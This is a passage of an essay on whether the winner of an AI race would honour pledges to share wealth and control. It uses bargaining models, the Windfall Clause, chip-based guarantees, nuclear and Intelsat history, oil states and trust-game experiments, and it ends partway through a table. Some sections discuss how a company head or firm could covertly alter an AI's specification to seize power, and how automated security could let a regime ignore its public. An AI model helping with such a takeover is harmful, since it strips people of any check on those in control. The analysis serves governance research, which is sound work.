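### How large a shift in power is too large

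Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that such bargains fail if power shifts by more, from one period to the next, than the two sides would save by not fighting. If war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and both sides are patient, the rising state's chance of victory has to jump by more than d/(1 − d) for the bargain to fail. For a war that destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the threshold is 25 percentage points.

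Smaller shifts in power leave room for a deal. Powell describes Fearon's result that when each small piece of territory changes the odds of victory only slightly, the stronger side gains ground through a series of modest demands and the two sides never fight. But if a mountain pass or river changes the odds abruptly and by enough, they may fight.

The states in these models accept losing power because resisting would mean a destructive war. An AI winner can resist by keeping its systems to itself, which may destroy very little. If d is close to zero, almost any loss of power is too large to bargain over, so the models don't imply that a winner could safely share its capability in small instalments. A winner that expected the first instalment to lead to demands for the rest would have little reason to start, unless it wanted to share for other reasons.

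### Adding fear to the condition

A winner keeps its promise if its motive, m, is at least as large as the direct cost. If it also worries about what the recipients might do, the condition becomes

m ≥ [u(W) − u(W − p)] + Δq × L

Here Δq is how much the payment raises the chance that the winner loses everything, and L is the satisfaction the winner would then lose. The security term is Δq × L.

Suppose the winner has an income of $1,000 trillion a year and has promised to pay out 0.1% of it, or $1 trillion. That comes to about $125 for each person alive. Suppose also that paying raises the winner's chance of losing everything by 0.1 percentage points. If we count only one year's income as the loss, this added risk has an expected cost of 0.001 × $1,000 trillion, or another $1 trillion, which doubles the cost of the promise.

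Counting only one year's income favors the argument from abundance, because a winner that permanently loses power also loses its income in every later year. If the winner discounts future income at 5% a year, all of that income has a present value of 20 years' income, which raises the security term to $20 trillion.

Suppose the winner becomes 100 times richer while the payment and the added risk stay the same. The payment is then only 0.001% of its income, but the expected loss of one year's income rises to $100 trillion.

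Those figures apply to a winner who values every dollar equally. The table adds a winner who values money logarithmically and would have to live on $100,000 a year after losing power.

| How the winner values income | Yearly income | Direct cost of paying $1 trillion | Security term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $1,000 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Linear | $100,000 trillion | $1 trillion | $100 trillion |
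| Logarithmic | $1,000 trillion | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| Logarithmic | $100,000 trillion | 0.00001 | 0.028 |

For the logarithmic winner, becoming 100 times richer cuts the direct cost to a hundredth of what it was and raises the security term by a fifth. If the winner's satisfaction has a ceiling, the security term levels off as the winner gets richer, and the winner still has nearly everything to lose even when it hardly notices the money it shares.

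The added risk might fall as the winner gets richer, because a trillion dollars would probably do less to help a challenger against a much richer winner. If Δq were inversely proportional to the winner's income, the security term would stay level for the linear winner and shrink for the logarithmic one. But this helps only with promises of a fixed sum, because a promised share of income grows with the winner's income, and so do the resources available to a challenger.

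Δq can also be negative. In nineteenth-century European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, a practice known as compensation. Fearon reads this as a way for a rising state to make others less inclined to attack it. If sharing makes the winner safer, fear gives the winner a reason to share, but only while others can still seriously harm it.

### Gifts that are hard to turn into power

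The size of Δq depends heavily on what the winner shares. Medicines, food, housing and entertainment are hard to use to overthrow anyone. Cash is riskier, because recipients can pool it and buy computing power, but a winner that controlled the supply of advanced chips could refuse to sell them any.

Even a very small added risk of ruin can deter the winner more than the direct cost of the payment. For a winner with logarithmic utility and $1,000 trillion a year, this happens once the payment adds more than about a 1 in 23,000 chance of ruin. For a winner 100 times richer, the threshold is about 1 in 2.8 million. Supplying medicine might well add less risk than that, but nobody could estimate such a small risk precisely, and a nervous winner could easily persuade itself that it was higher.

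Access to AI services is riskier to share than medicine, but the winner can control the risk. If it runs the systems on its own computers, it can monitor what people do with them, limit how much they use, hold back the newest models, and cut off anyone who looks dangerous. But being able to cut people off also makes it easy for the winner to break its promise to share.

The capability itself is much harder to take back. Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues warn that sharing can spread dangerous capabilities and intensify competition between developers. A recipient that can train its own models may also improve what it received, so Δq could keep growing long after the transfer.

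The gifts that are safest for a winner to give also leave the recipients with the least leverage. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race in which a leader tries to persuade a laggard to stop competing. If the leader pays in money and continues its research, its lead grows and it has less to fear from a renewed race. Eventually it may be able to stop paying without consequence. The laggard expects this and would rather resume racing before that point, which gives the leader reason to stop paying even earlier. In some versions of the model, this reasoning repeats back to the start of the deal, so the two sides never agree to one.

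Sharing technology can work where money fails, because it keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader cheats. Such deals sometimes hold even when one side can't check whether the other is complying. But when the prize for winning is large, they often hold only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the two sides cooperate if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to stop sharing.

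An outright winner is too far ahead for this kind of deal. It could make such a deal possible again by helping others catch up, but that would give them the power to punish it, which a fearful winner wants to avoid.

### Guarantees built into the chips

Better hardware might solve this problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposed device that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The device could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used and block uses that broke agreed rules.

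This could reassure both sides. A winner could send a model to chips in another country without being able to take it back or see what people did with it. The recipients couldn't copy the model out or remove its safeguards. They would be able to make the promise missing from Fearon's model, because their chips would not run the work they had promised not to do.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a mutual veto, in which each bloc of countries could disable much of the others' AI computing power. They expect countries to use it mainly as leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

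All of this requires rivals to trust the same device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that mutually suspicious blocs could each build a processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching an attempt to slip in 1,000 compromised chips. Secret factories and stockpiles of ordinary chips would remain a problem.

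Patell and Guest point out that the technology may still need several years of development. Even an AI system that couldn't design weapons might contribute to research that somebody later used to build them. They also examine a simpler arrangement, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control. The United States could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. However, a country with powerful enough AI might take its chips back by force, or own so many others that it wouldn't care about losing them.

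These devices have to be in place before anyone wins. Aarne and Petrie expect countries that are behind to press for guarantees early, while they still have military and economic leverage, because later they may be too weak to get them. Once someone has won, the winner would have to install the devices voluntarily, and a winner willing to give others a veto over its computers would probably have kept its promise anyway.

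### The winner with nothing to fear

If nobody could ever overthrow the winner, Δq would be zero and the security term would disappear, so the winner might seem to escape the problem.

For goods and income, this reply is largely right. Receiving medicine and a comfortable income from such a winner does not make people a threat to it. But nobody can punish a winner this secure, so whether it keeps its promise again depends entirely on its motives. Less secure winners have more to fear from sharing, but also more to fear from breaking their word. The danger of sharing and the strength of outside enforcement tend to rise and fall together because both come from other people's power.

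The reply that an unassailable winner can safely share fails when what it shares is AI capability. The winner may be unassailable only because nobody else can build systems like its own, so sharing enough of that capability could end its security.

The winner may also be unsure how secure it is. Patell and Guest think adversaries would be uncertain whether an American lead in AI gave the United States overwhelming power, and American leaders could be just as uncertain. In the example above, a rise in risk of one-tenth of a percentage point doubled the cost of the promise. A government that was 99% sure of its position could still see a rise that large, because it would have a 1% doubt about its security.

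### Signing the Windfall Clause before and after the leader is known

One formal result appears more encouraging. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) found that firms racing to build advanced AI would often want to sign the Windfall Clause and would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead.

They start from a race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each firm has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the world avoids a disaster, which would leave every firm with nothing. The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how bad it is for a firm to see a rival win, as a fraction of how bad a disaster would be.

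If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the bitterness of the rivalry, up to a maximum of 1. A smaller lead or a more bitter rivalry therefore makes the race more dangerous.

Under the Clause, the winner donates a share τ of its prize. Firms would rather keep the money, but they see some value in donating it. "Donation enmity" measures how bad they consider a donated dollar, from 0 (as good as a dollar they keep) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Because the donation goes to causes the losers also value, losing is less bad, and firms take fewer risks to avoid it.

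Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and donation enmity is 0.4. Without the Clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so it has a 40% chance of enjoying a prize worth 1. With a pledge to donate 75%, rivalry falls enough that the leader can choose full safety, and it is certain to win a prize worth 0.7 to it after the donation. Even a leader that knows it is ahead therefore prefers the Clause, because 0.7 is more than the 0.4 it could expect without it.

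In a typical two-firm race, Bova and colleagues find that firms would agree to donate the entire prize if donation enmity is at most 0.4. Firms become more willing to sign as the race gets more dangerous, because the Clause then prevents more harm. A firm that learns it is leading might want to negotiate a smaller donation, but it would usually rather keep the original deal than have none. Bova and colleagues therefore conclude that an early pledge is credible.

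But all of this happens before the race ends. The leader stays in because leaving would make the race more dangerous. Once it has won safely, that danger has passed. In the example, it can donate as promised and be left with 0.7, or refuse and keep the full 1. It would be indifferent only if donation enmity were zero, meaning it valued the good causes as much as its own profits.

The winner doesn't have this choice in the model, because the payoffs assume that it donates. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might renege, and say the largest concern about the Clause's credibility is whether firms will honour their commitments. They reply that firms have a strong incentive to find a way to bind themselves, since all of them gain from a safer race. That is a good reason to look for an enforcement mechanism, but it doesn't show that a winner would pay without one. The model also leaves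 out the security term, since the donations never make anyone a threat to the winner.

### What the nuclear powers shared

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, which makes it one of the closest historical parallels to an AI winner. It had also promised to share. In 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed that their countries would continue full collaboration on atomic energy after the war, for both military and commercial purposes, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended that collaboration.

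Few people in Congress knew about the agreement, so this wasn't simply a decision to break a promise. But it shows how easily a promise can lapse when the people in charge change. Britain built its own atomic bomb and then a hydrogen bomb, and close cooperation resumed in 1958, when Britain had much more to offer.

In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority. The United States would give up its bombs only once a system of inspection and control was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side was asking the other to take the risk of going first, and the plan failed. Historians still disagree about how seriously either side meant its offer.

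The United States had already lost its nuclear monopoly when President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace in 1953. He proposed that governments contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would make it available for electricity, medicine and farming. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but most help went directly from one country to another. The United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries.

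Countries did give each other civil nuclear assistance, but it also showed why suppliers might be afraid to give it. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. Stafford and Trager cite research finding that most major suppliers then required recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. Some studies they cite also suggest that countries receiving civil nuclear assistance became more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually get them.

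The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the exchange explicit. The first US and Soviet drafts focused on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without these weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. In return for accepting it, they got the treaty to commit all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

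They kept the first promise far better than the second. By 2004 almost 60 countries were operating or building reactors, according to a United Nations report that Stafford and Trager quote. At least 40 had the industry and knowledge to build weapons fairly quickly, yet only nine countries have them today. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a trade, because the United States had not committed to helping members and also helped some countries that stayed outside it.

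The disarmament promise had no deadline. The American and Soviet arsenals of long-range warheads kept growing for most of the next two decades. A treaty signed in 1991 cut them to about 6,000 deployed warheads on each side. More than half a century after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all five nuclear powers it recognised still have nuclear weapons.

The nuclear powers shared technology for electricity and medicine, under inspection, and kept the weapons to themselves, as we would expect from the security term. But they were not winners in the sense used here, since they had each other to worry about. Stafford and Trager think the nuclear powers offered civil technology partly because several other countries could soon have built their own bombs. An AI winner would not face that pressure.

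### Limits on sharing AI in 2026

AI developers already let people use a system without giving them everything it can do. In November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. Customers of either version use the model without receiving a copy of it.

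The main worry here is that somebody will use the model to attack third parties, rather than to overthrow Anthropic. But a winner could use the same arrangement to protect itself, and could easily describe the restrictions as a safety measure. Outsiders might struggle to tell which purpose they served.

China's government made a similar distinction in October 2026, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign company could therefore keep using a restricted model online, but installing it on its own computers would fall under the controls. The draft also exempts technology already public through research papers or open-source releases. The commerce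 ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

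## Political theory and cases: sharing income without sharing control

A company that lets people use its AI system through a website gives them a service but keeps control of every decision about it. As the company gets richer, it can give every user more of the service, but it can't give every user more say, because the shares of control over any decision add up to 100%.

If the world economy grows 50-fold and everyone keeps the same share of it, everyone can spend 50 times as much as before. But growth doesn't increase everyone's share of the votes. Each vote may matter more in the larger economy, but nobody gains influence over the result unless somebody else loses it.

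The direct sacrifice of sharing control doesn't shrink as the winner gets richer, as the sacrifice of giving away a fixed sum of money usually does. It may well grow, because whoever controls the AI systems also decides what happens to the wealth.

### A hundred votes

A board that decides everything by simple majority might run the winner's AI systems, with the winner starting with all 100 votes. If the winner gives away 49, it still wins every vote, and the recipients control nothing. If it gives 51 to a bloc that always votes together, the bloc wins every vote, and the winner's remaining 49 are useless. If each side has 50, neither can act without the other's agreement.

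Whether the recipients are united matters a great deal. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure how much. In their method, voters join a proposal one at a time, in random order. The voter who brings the total up to a majority is pivotal, and a voter's power is the share of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal. Each order has exactly one pivotal voter, so the voters' powers add up to one.

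Now suppose the winner gives its 51 votes to 51 separate people. Anywhere from 0 to 51 of them may join before the winner does, and these 52 cases are equally likely. The winner's remaining 49 votes are decisive if between 2 and 50 people have already joined, which happens in 49 of the 52 cases. The winner therefore keeps 94% of the power after giving away most of the votes.

A winner could therefore truthfully announce that the public held a majority, and lose very little power so long as the public never organised. But the measure assumes that all voting orders are equally likely, and people with a shared grievance against the winner might well vote together, which would reduce the winner's power from 94% to zero.

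One gentler way to divide control is to let each person decide about their own body, home and savings. This is probably the control the winner would mind giving up least, since it might hardly care what people chose. But someone would still have to decide where each person's authority ends and what happens when people's choices conflict, and a winner that kept this power could take back the rest.

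### How much power people want

Winners might not mind losing control very much. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that typical people value additional power less as they gain more of it, and that this drop is fairly fast. They suggest that most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. Both options give power over one life on average, so anyone with this preference values power over their own life more than power over each additional life. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that any scheme for governing advanced AI should leave people a decent degree of control over their own lives, perhaps through inalienable rights.

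The example is about people who don't yet know who will win. A winner already has power over its own life and everyone else's, and sharing control might give other people power over its life. The people in the example would dislike that risk because they are cautious, so they might keep absolute power if it came to them, even if they would never gamble to get it.

Scott Alexander made a related argument from caution in a discussion that followed Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026). Lermen had blamed the idea that OpenAI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies on a "huge lack of imagination". Alexander agreed that property rights might not survive but defended their survival as one of many possibilities. He expects AI systems to keep following their developer's specification, and he doubts that a company head could secretly rewrite it to serve himself, because the alignment team,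 the shareholders and the government would object. Alexander thinks only an almost unimaginably megalomaniacal person would risk prison by trying when he could accept a trillionaire's fortune instead.

Critics replied that a trillion dollars is trivial compared with ruling everything. One pointed out that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by putting loyal people in key posts. A company head already chooses who fills many of his company's key posts, the critic argued, and would need to buy off only a few people. Alexander answered that several of OpenAI's alignment teams had criticised its head, left and founded competitors, so he might not be able to count on their silence. The plotters would also need months to alter every important model, and nobody could alert the government in that time. Alexander compared the plan to a hospital director getting staff to poison the 1% of patients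 he disliked.

An invented example shows where they differ. If prison has a value of 0 and a trillionaire's life has a value of 1, a coup with a 10% chance of success is worth attempting only for someone who values ruling everything at more than 10. If the chance is 90%, the threshold falls to about 1.11. Alexander thinks the chance is low and that few people value power so highly, while his critics dispute both.

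The argument supports a sharing pledge much less, because it is about seizing control, which a winner by definition already has. A winner would not have to gamble to keep control, and nobody can send a winner to prison, so even somebody who valued ruling everything at 1.01 would have a reason to keep control.

Winners are also unlikely to be typical people. Someone who wanted power only over their own life would have little reason to spend decades trying to run a government or an AI company. Alexander himself assumes that the heads of such companies are far more power-hungry than the rest of us. Another participant raised the more ordinary worry that a whole company, rather than a lone plotter, might direct its AI to serve the company at everyone else's expense. The staff who might otherwise have blown the whistle would then be among those who gained.

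Money could survive without control being shared. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the most advanced systems. Everyone has enough and many people become billionaires, but even the richest rank below the committee.

### Why power is so hard to sell

Even if the winner and everyone else all want control, they might strike a bargain. The economist Ronald Coase argued that when people can bargain freely and enforce their deals, they will find the arrangement that creates the most value, whoever starts with the legal rights. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't matter much who holds political power. A ruler whose policies did more harm than good could accept a payment to change them, and everyone would be better off.

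Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) explains why bargains about political power can fail. Private bargains work because a court can enforce them, but no higher authority can make the holder of political power keep a bargain about that power.

Suppose a ruler takes 10 a year from a country and leaves its citizens 20. If the ruler stepped down, the country would produce 100. The citizens could offer the ruler a pension of 30 a year, which would leave them with 70. But once the ruler stepped down, they would have no reason to keep paying. They could instead pay the ruler to stay and govern better, but the ruler could then take the money and govern as before. So the ruler stays, and the country produces 30 instead of 100.

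An AI winner faces both halves of the problem, since it must either give up control and trust others to pay it a guaranteed income, or keep control and have others trust its promise to pay them. A winner also has less to gain from a bargain than Acemoglu's ruler. Rulers who can seize anything tend to have poor countries, because their subjects see little point in investing, so these rulers have some reason to limit their own power. A winner whose machines do all the work doesn't need anyone else to invest.

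### The vote as a promise

Rulers have sometimes given up control all the same. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 raised the number of voters from about 490,000 to about 800,000, and by 1884 further acts had given the vote to around 60% of adult men. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that the poor would not have believed a promise of money instead, because unrest passes and the rich would then have had no reason to keep paying. With the vote, the poor could keep demanding the money after the unrest ended.

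Here is a simplified version of their model with invented numbers. The poor can threaten revolution only in some years, and a revolution would be worth 5 to them. The rich can pay them at most 1 a year, and will pay only in years when there is a threat. Everyone values next year's money at nine-tenths of this year's. If threats come up with probability q each year, then to people who are threatening revolution now, the payments are worth

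1 + 9q

With q at 0.2, the payments are worth 2.8. The poor would rather revolt, so the rich have to offer them the vote, which is worth 10 because it secures a payment every year. With q at 0.5, the payments are worth 5.5, and the rich can prevent a revolt with money alone and keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany before the First World War had generous social insurance, a strong socialist movement and only limited democracy.

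For an AI winner, q is zero and there is no threat this year either, so the model predicts that the winner will share neither money nor votes. Earl Grey, the prime minister who carried the 1832 reform, said that its principle was to prevent the necessity for revolution, and an AI winner does not have that reason to share.

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offer a less gloomy explanation in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). Politicians can win a small electorate by doing favours for small groups, but as the number of voters grows, this becomes too expensive and they compete by offering things that benefit everyone, such as clean water. Much of the elite may prefer this and vote for reform without being frightened into it. In principle an AI winner could be in the same position, but only if it wanted something that only a wider electorate could bring about. A small group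 that already agreed on its aims could provide clean water without extending the vote.

### The kindly master

The economists worry that the payments will stop, but philosophers in the republican tradition think something is wrong even if they continue. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes. The slave lives well only because the master is in a good mood, and has to keep him in it. Pettit calls this domination, and his remedy is to give the weaker party some power to contest what the stronger one does.

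A winner that pays everybody a large income and could stop at any time is in the master's position. People might keep quiet about its faults, flatter it, or avoid friends it disliked, even if it never threatened anybody. By this standard, recipients would still be dependent even if the winner always kept its pledge to share.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the rival view of freedom as the absence of interference, reply that the slave's freedom depends on how likely the master is to interfere. On their view, a slave whose master will almost certainly never interfere has lost little freedom. This favors the argument from abundance, since a winner that finds the payments trivial may be very unlikely to stop them. But that probability depends on the character of the winner and its successors, which the recipients can't judge with much confidence and can't change.

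### States that pay and states that ask

The rulers of oil-rich monarchies need the public's money less than most governments do. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and unemployment benefits. He did not offer an elected national parliament, and the king still appoints all 150 members of the council that advises on laws. In 2011 Kuwait also gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, or about $3,500, and more than a year of free basic food. Kuwait had an elected parliament with more power than most in the region, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

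The payments are often generous, but they depend on the ruler's budget. In 2018 Saudi Arabia began paying state employees an extra 1,000 riyals a month, about $267, to help with the cost of living. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, the government stopped the allowance and raised the sales tax from 5% to 15%, and Saudis had no vote on either measure.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil itself keeps such rulers in power. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. One reason he gives is that governments with oil can tax lightly and spend freely, which weakens the demand for a say in government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that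 they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that the harm began only after the 1970s, when governments took over the oil from foreign companies and so gained direct control of the income.

Norway found its oil in 1969, more than half a century after all its men and women had won the vote. It pays no oil dividend to individuals. The money goes into a fund, which was worth 19.7 trillion kroner at the end of 2024, or more than $300,000 for each resident. Parliament decides how much to spend each year under a guideline that now stands at 3% of the fund. Norwegians therefore receive less cash from the state's oil than Kuwaitis sometimes have, but they have much more say in how the money is used. The order of events probably explains most of the difference. Voters could already remove Norwegian politicians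 when the oil money arrived, so the politicians never had to decide whether to hand over control of it.

Even the Gulf's rulers need people to guard palaces and drill for oil. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or wider elites, and that its members could then keep more of the country's output for themselves. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that democracies could turn autocratic once neither the economy nor the army needs human labour. Norway's voters controlled their government before the oil money arrived, but such control might not protect voters in a country whose government no longer needed them.

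### Alaska's shrinking dividend

Alaska has shared oil money in cash for longer than anywhere else. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund, and since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The first dividend was $1,000, and a formula in state law set the later ones. Governors and legislators followed that formula for more than thirty years. In 1999 they asked voters whether the government could spend some of the earnings on public services, and about 83% said no.

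Then oil revenue fell, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. Opponents sued, and the following year the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the formula was not binding because legislators have to approve the money each year like any other spending. Legislators have set the amount ever since. The dividend reached $3,284 in 2022, including a supplement for energy costs, and was back to $1,000 in 2025. That was the same amount as in 1982, before adjusting for inflation, and less than a third of what the old formula would have paid.

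Alaskans had political power that the Saudis lacked. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship on a promise to restore full dividends. He couldn't get the legislature to agree, because full dividends would have meant deep cuts to services or new taxes in a state without an income tax. People who share control of a budget may decide, through their representatives, to pay themselves less.

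Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal. Legislators can't spend it unless voters amend the constitution, and so far they haven't spent it. Only an ordinary law protected the dividend, and the state cut it as soon as money was short. An AI winner might never be short of money, which supports the argument from abundance, but its promise would have even less protection than an ordinary law provides.

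### Intelsat

Unlike these rulers, the United States gave up some control of a field it already dominated, communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends this case as a model for an international project to build AI as capable as the best human experts.

In the early 1960s the United States had a large technical lead and enough money to build a global satellite network alone. COMSAT, the company the government set up for the purpose, raised $200 million from investors and had ordered the first satellite before any treaty existed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they couldn't. Yet in 1964 the United States joined with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to form Intelsat, whose members would own the network jointly.

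Each member's votes depended on its use of the system. The United States began with 60.1%, and under the rules its share could never fall below 50.5%, however many countries joined. A simple majority rule would have given it full control, like the winner who gives away 49 votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For certain decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so on these Europe could only delay the Americans. The other members could never pass anything without the United States. In practice, the members, including the United States, settled most questions unanimously.

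The other members accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The United States had promised to renegotiate and expected to get worse terms the next time, which it did. Under the agreements that took effect in 1973, its share of the vote could not exceed 40% however much it used the system, and COMSAT was to hand over management by 1979. *What Projects Today Could Most Improve a Post-AGI World?* concludes from this that major new institutions should expire unless their members renew them.

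Intelsat is the best example here of a leader, the United States, that promised to share control and then did. Other countries had put no substantial pressure on it to share, but it wanted something it couldn't get alone. It was competing with the Soviet Union for the goodwill of poorer countries, and imposing a network on them would have undermined that effort. The satellites were also useless without ground stations on other countries' soil. When the Cold War ended, American interest in the arrangement faded, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

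The stakes were also lower with Intelsat. The US armed forces had their own satellites, and the United States could have lost every Intelsat vote and remained the most powerful country in the world. An AI winner that shared control of its systems might be sharing control of everything. Forethought accepts that the stakes are higher with AI, but notes that the United States relies on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. That reliance is a good reason for the United States to share control now, but the reason would no longer apply once somebody had won outright.

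### Galaxies nobody may sell

A dispute in 2026 concerned whether people should be able to sell their share. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend that the United States and China slow down together and share the gains widely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the scenario's dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later. Other countries get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth, in return for following the rules. They never get a proper vote, and Scott Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

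In the epilogue, the rich buy up other people's tradable claims on space. The critic who worried about the effect on lifespans also objected to making this inequality permanent. He compared the claims to the vouchers that Russia's government gave citizens from 1992, which they could exchange for shares in state companies. Most people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the country's industry.

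The arithmetic of voting helps to explain why people sell so cheaply. If 100 people have one vote each, a single vote almost never decides anything, so its owner gives up very little by selling it. But a buyer who collects 49 votes has 94% of the power. Each sale is reasonable on its own, yet together the sellers hand over control for much less than it is worth. Claims on galaxies aren't votes, but another participant in the dispute expected their owners to use their wealth to gain power anyway, by paying for laws that favour them.

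The critic proposed making the shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. Americans already can't legally sign away their Social Security benefits, and people in most countries can't legally sell a kidney or their vote. The *AI 2040* team had suggested only a waiting period before people could sell, and thought even that somewhat paternalistic. A ban would certainly block some trades that both sides wanted, but the critic replied that people aren't allowed to sell themselves into slavery either, even willingly.

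He also proposed that people divide only what lies within 1,000 light years now, and hold a new competition or civic process for each further 1,000-light-year shell. The team had floated a similar idea of releasing a tenth of the resources immediately, a tenth after a century and another tenth after a millennium. Readers pointed out that somebody could cheat by making thousands of copies of themselves, or thousands of obedient descendants, before each round. The critic suggested counting all the copies as one person. Answering a different objection to the epilogue, one AI Futures Project author said that in practice people should leave most such questions to AI systems wise enough to solve them, and that the team had sketched particular solutions to be concrete.

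Someone has to enforce each of these schemes. *Dos Capital*, an essay on the forecast that patient investors will come to own galaxies, lists among the forecast's unstated assumptions that everyone will respect property claims of any size indefinitely. One reader of the *AI 2040* proposals doubted that people would. If the galaxies together sold for less than about 1% of the world's present assets, or roughly $250 each, he expected whoever held power a thousand years later to declare the sale unfair and reverse it, or to shoot down the owners' spacecraft.

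Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* takes up a suggestion from the *AI 2040* supplement on space that enforcement could begin with requirements on every probe sent out to settle new places. Superintelligent AI on board would watch for violations. A ban on selling galaxies would then be quite practical, and billionaires couldn't get round it by offering a good price. But a winner that controlled the AI on the probes could change the rules about who owned each galaxy, so it wouldn't need to buy any.

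## Experiments on promises and generosity when the stakes are large

A winner needs some motive to keep its promise, however small a fraction of its wealth that would take. No one can deduce from theory how strong that motive is, but economists have spent decades measuring something like it in ordinary people, usually by giving them money and a chance to keep all of it.

### Giving when nobody can refuse

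In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. An AI winner is in the dictator's position, because nobody can punish it for keeping everything. Generous offers in the ultimatum game are weaker evidence of how such a winner would behave, since the person making the offer may be generous only to avoid rejection.

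Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019) report in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* that people in industrialised societies typically offer 40% to 50% of the money in the ultimatum game. For the dictator game, they cite a meta-analysis by Christoph Engel, who found that dictators give away about 28% on average and that 36% give nothing. Most people therefore have some motive to share even with a stranger they owe nothing, but they share a good deal less when the stranger can't refuse.

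The dictator game leaves out two important features of a sharing pledge. The dictator hasn't promised anything, and the recipient hasn't helped the dictator get the money. A trust game can include both the promise and the help.

### A promise worth four dollars

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, paired up anonymous players in a classroom at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Player A could stay out of the game, in which case both players got $5, or trust player B. B could then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and let a die decide A's payment, which was $12 five times out of six and otherwise nothing. If A got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or the die had come up badly.

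In some sessions, B could first send A a written message. The message wasn't binding, but many B's used it to promise to cooperate. B's chose without knowing whether A had trusted them, and their choice counted only if A had. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which each player got $7 if A stayed out, which made trusting B less attractive.

| Share of B's who cooperated | $5 each if A stays out | $7 each if A stays out |
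|---|---|---|
| B could not send a message | 44% | 25% |
| B could send a message | 67% | 49% |
| B sent a promise | 75% | 83% |
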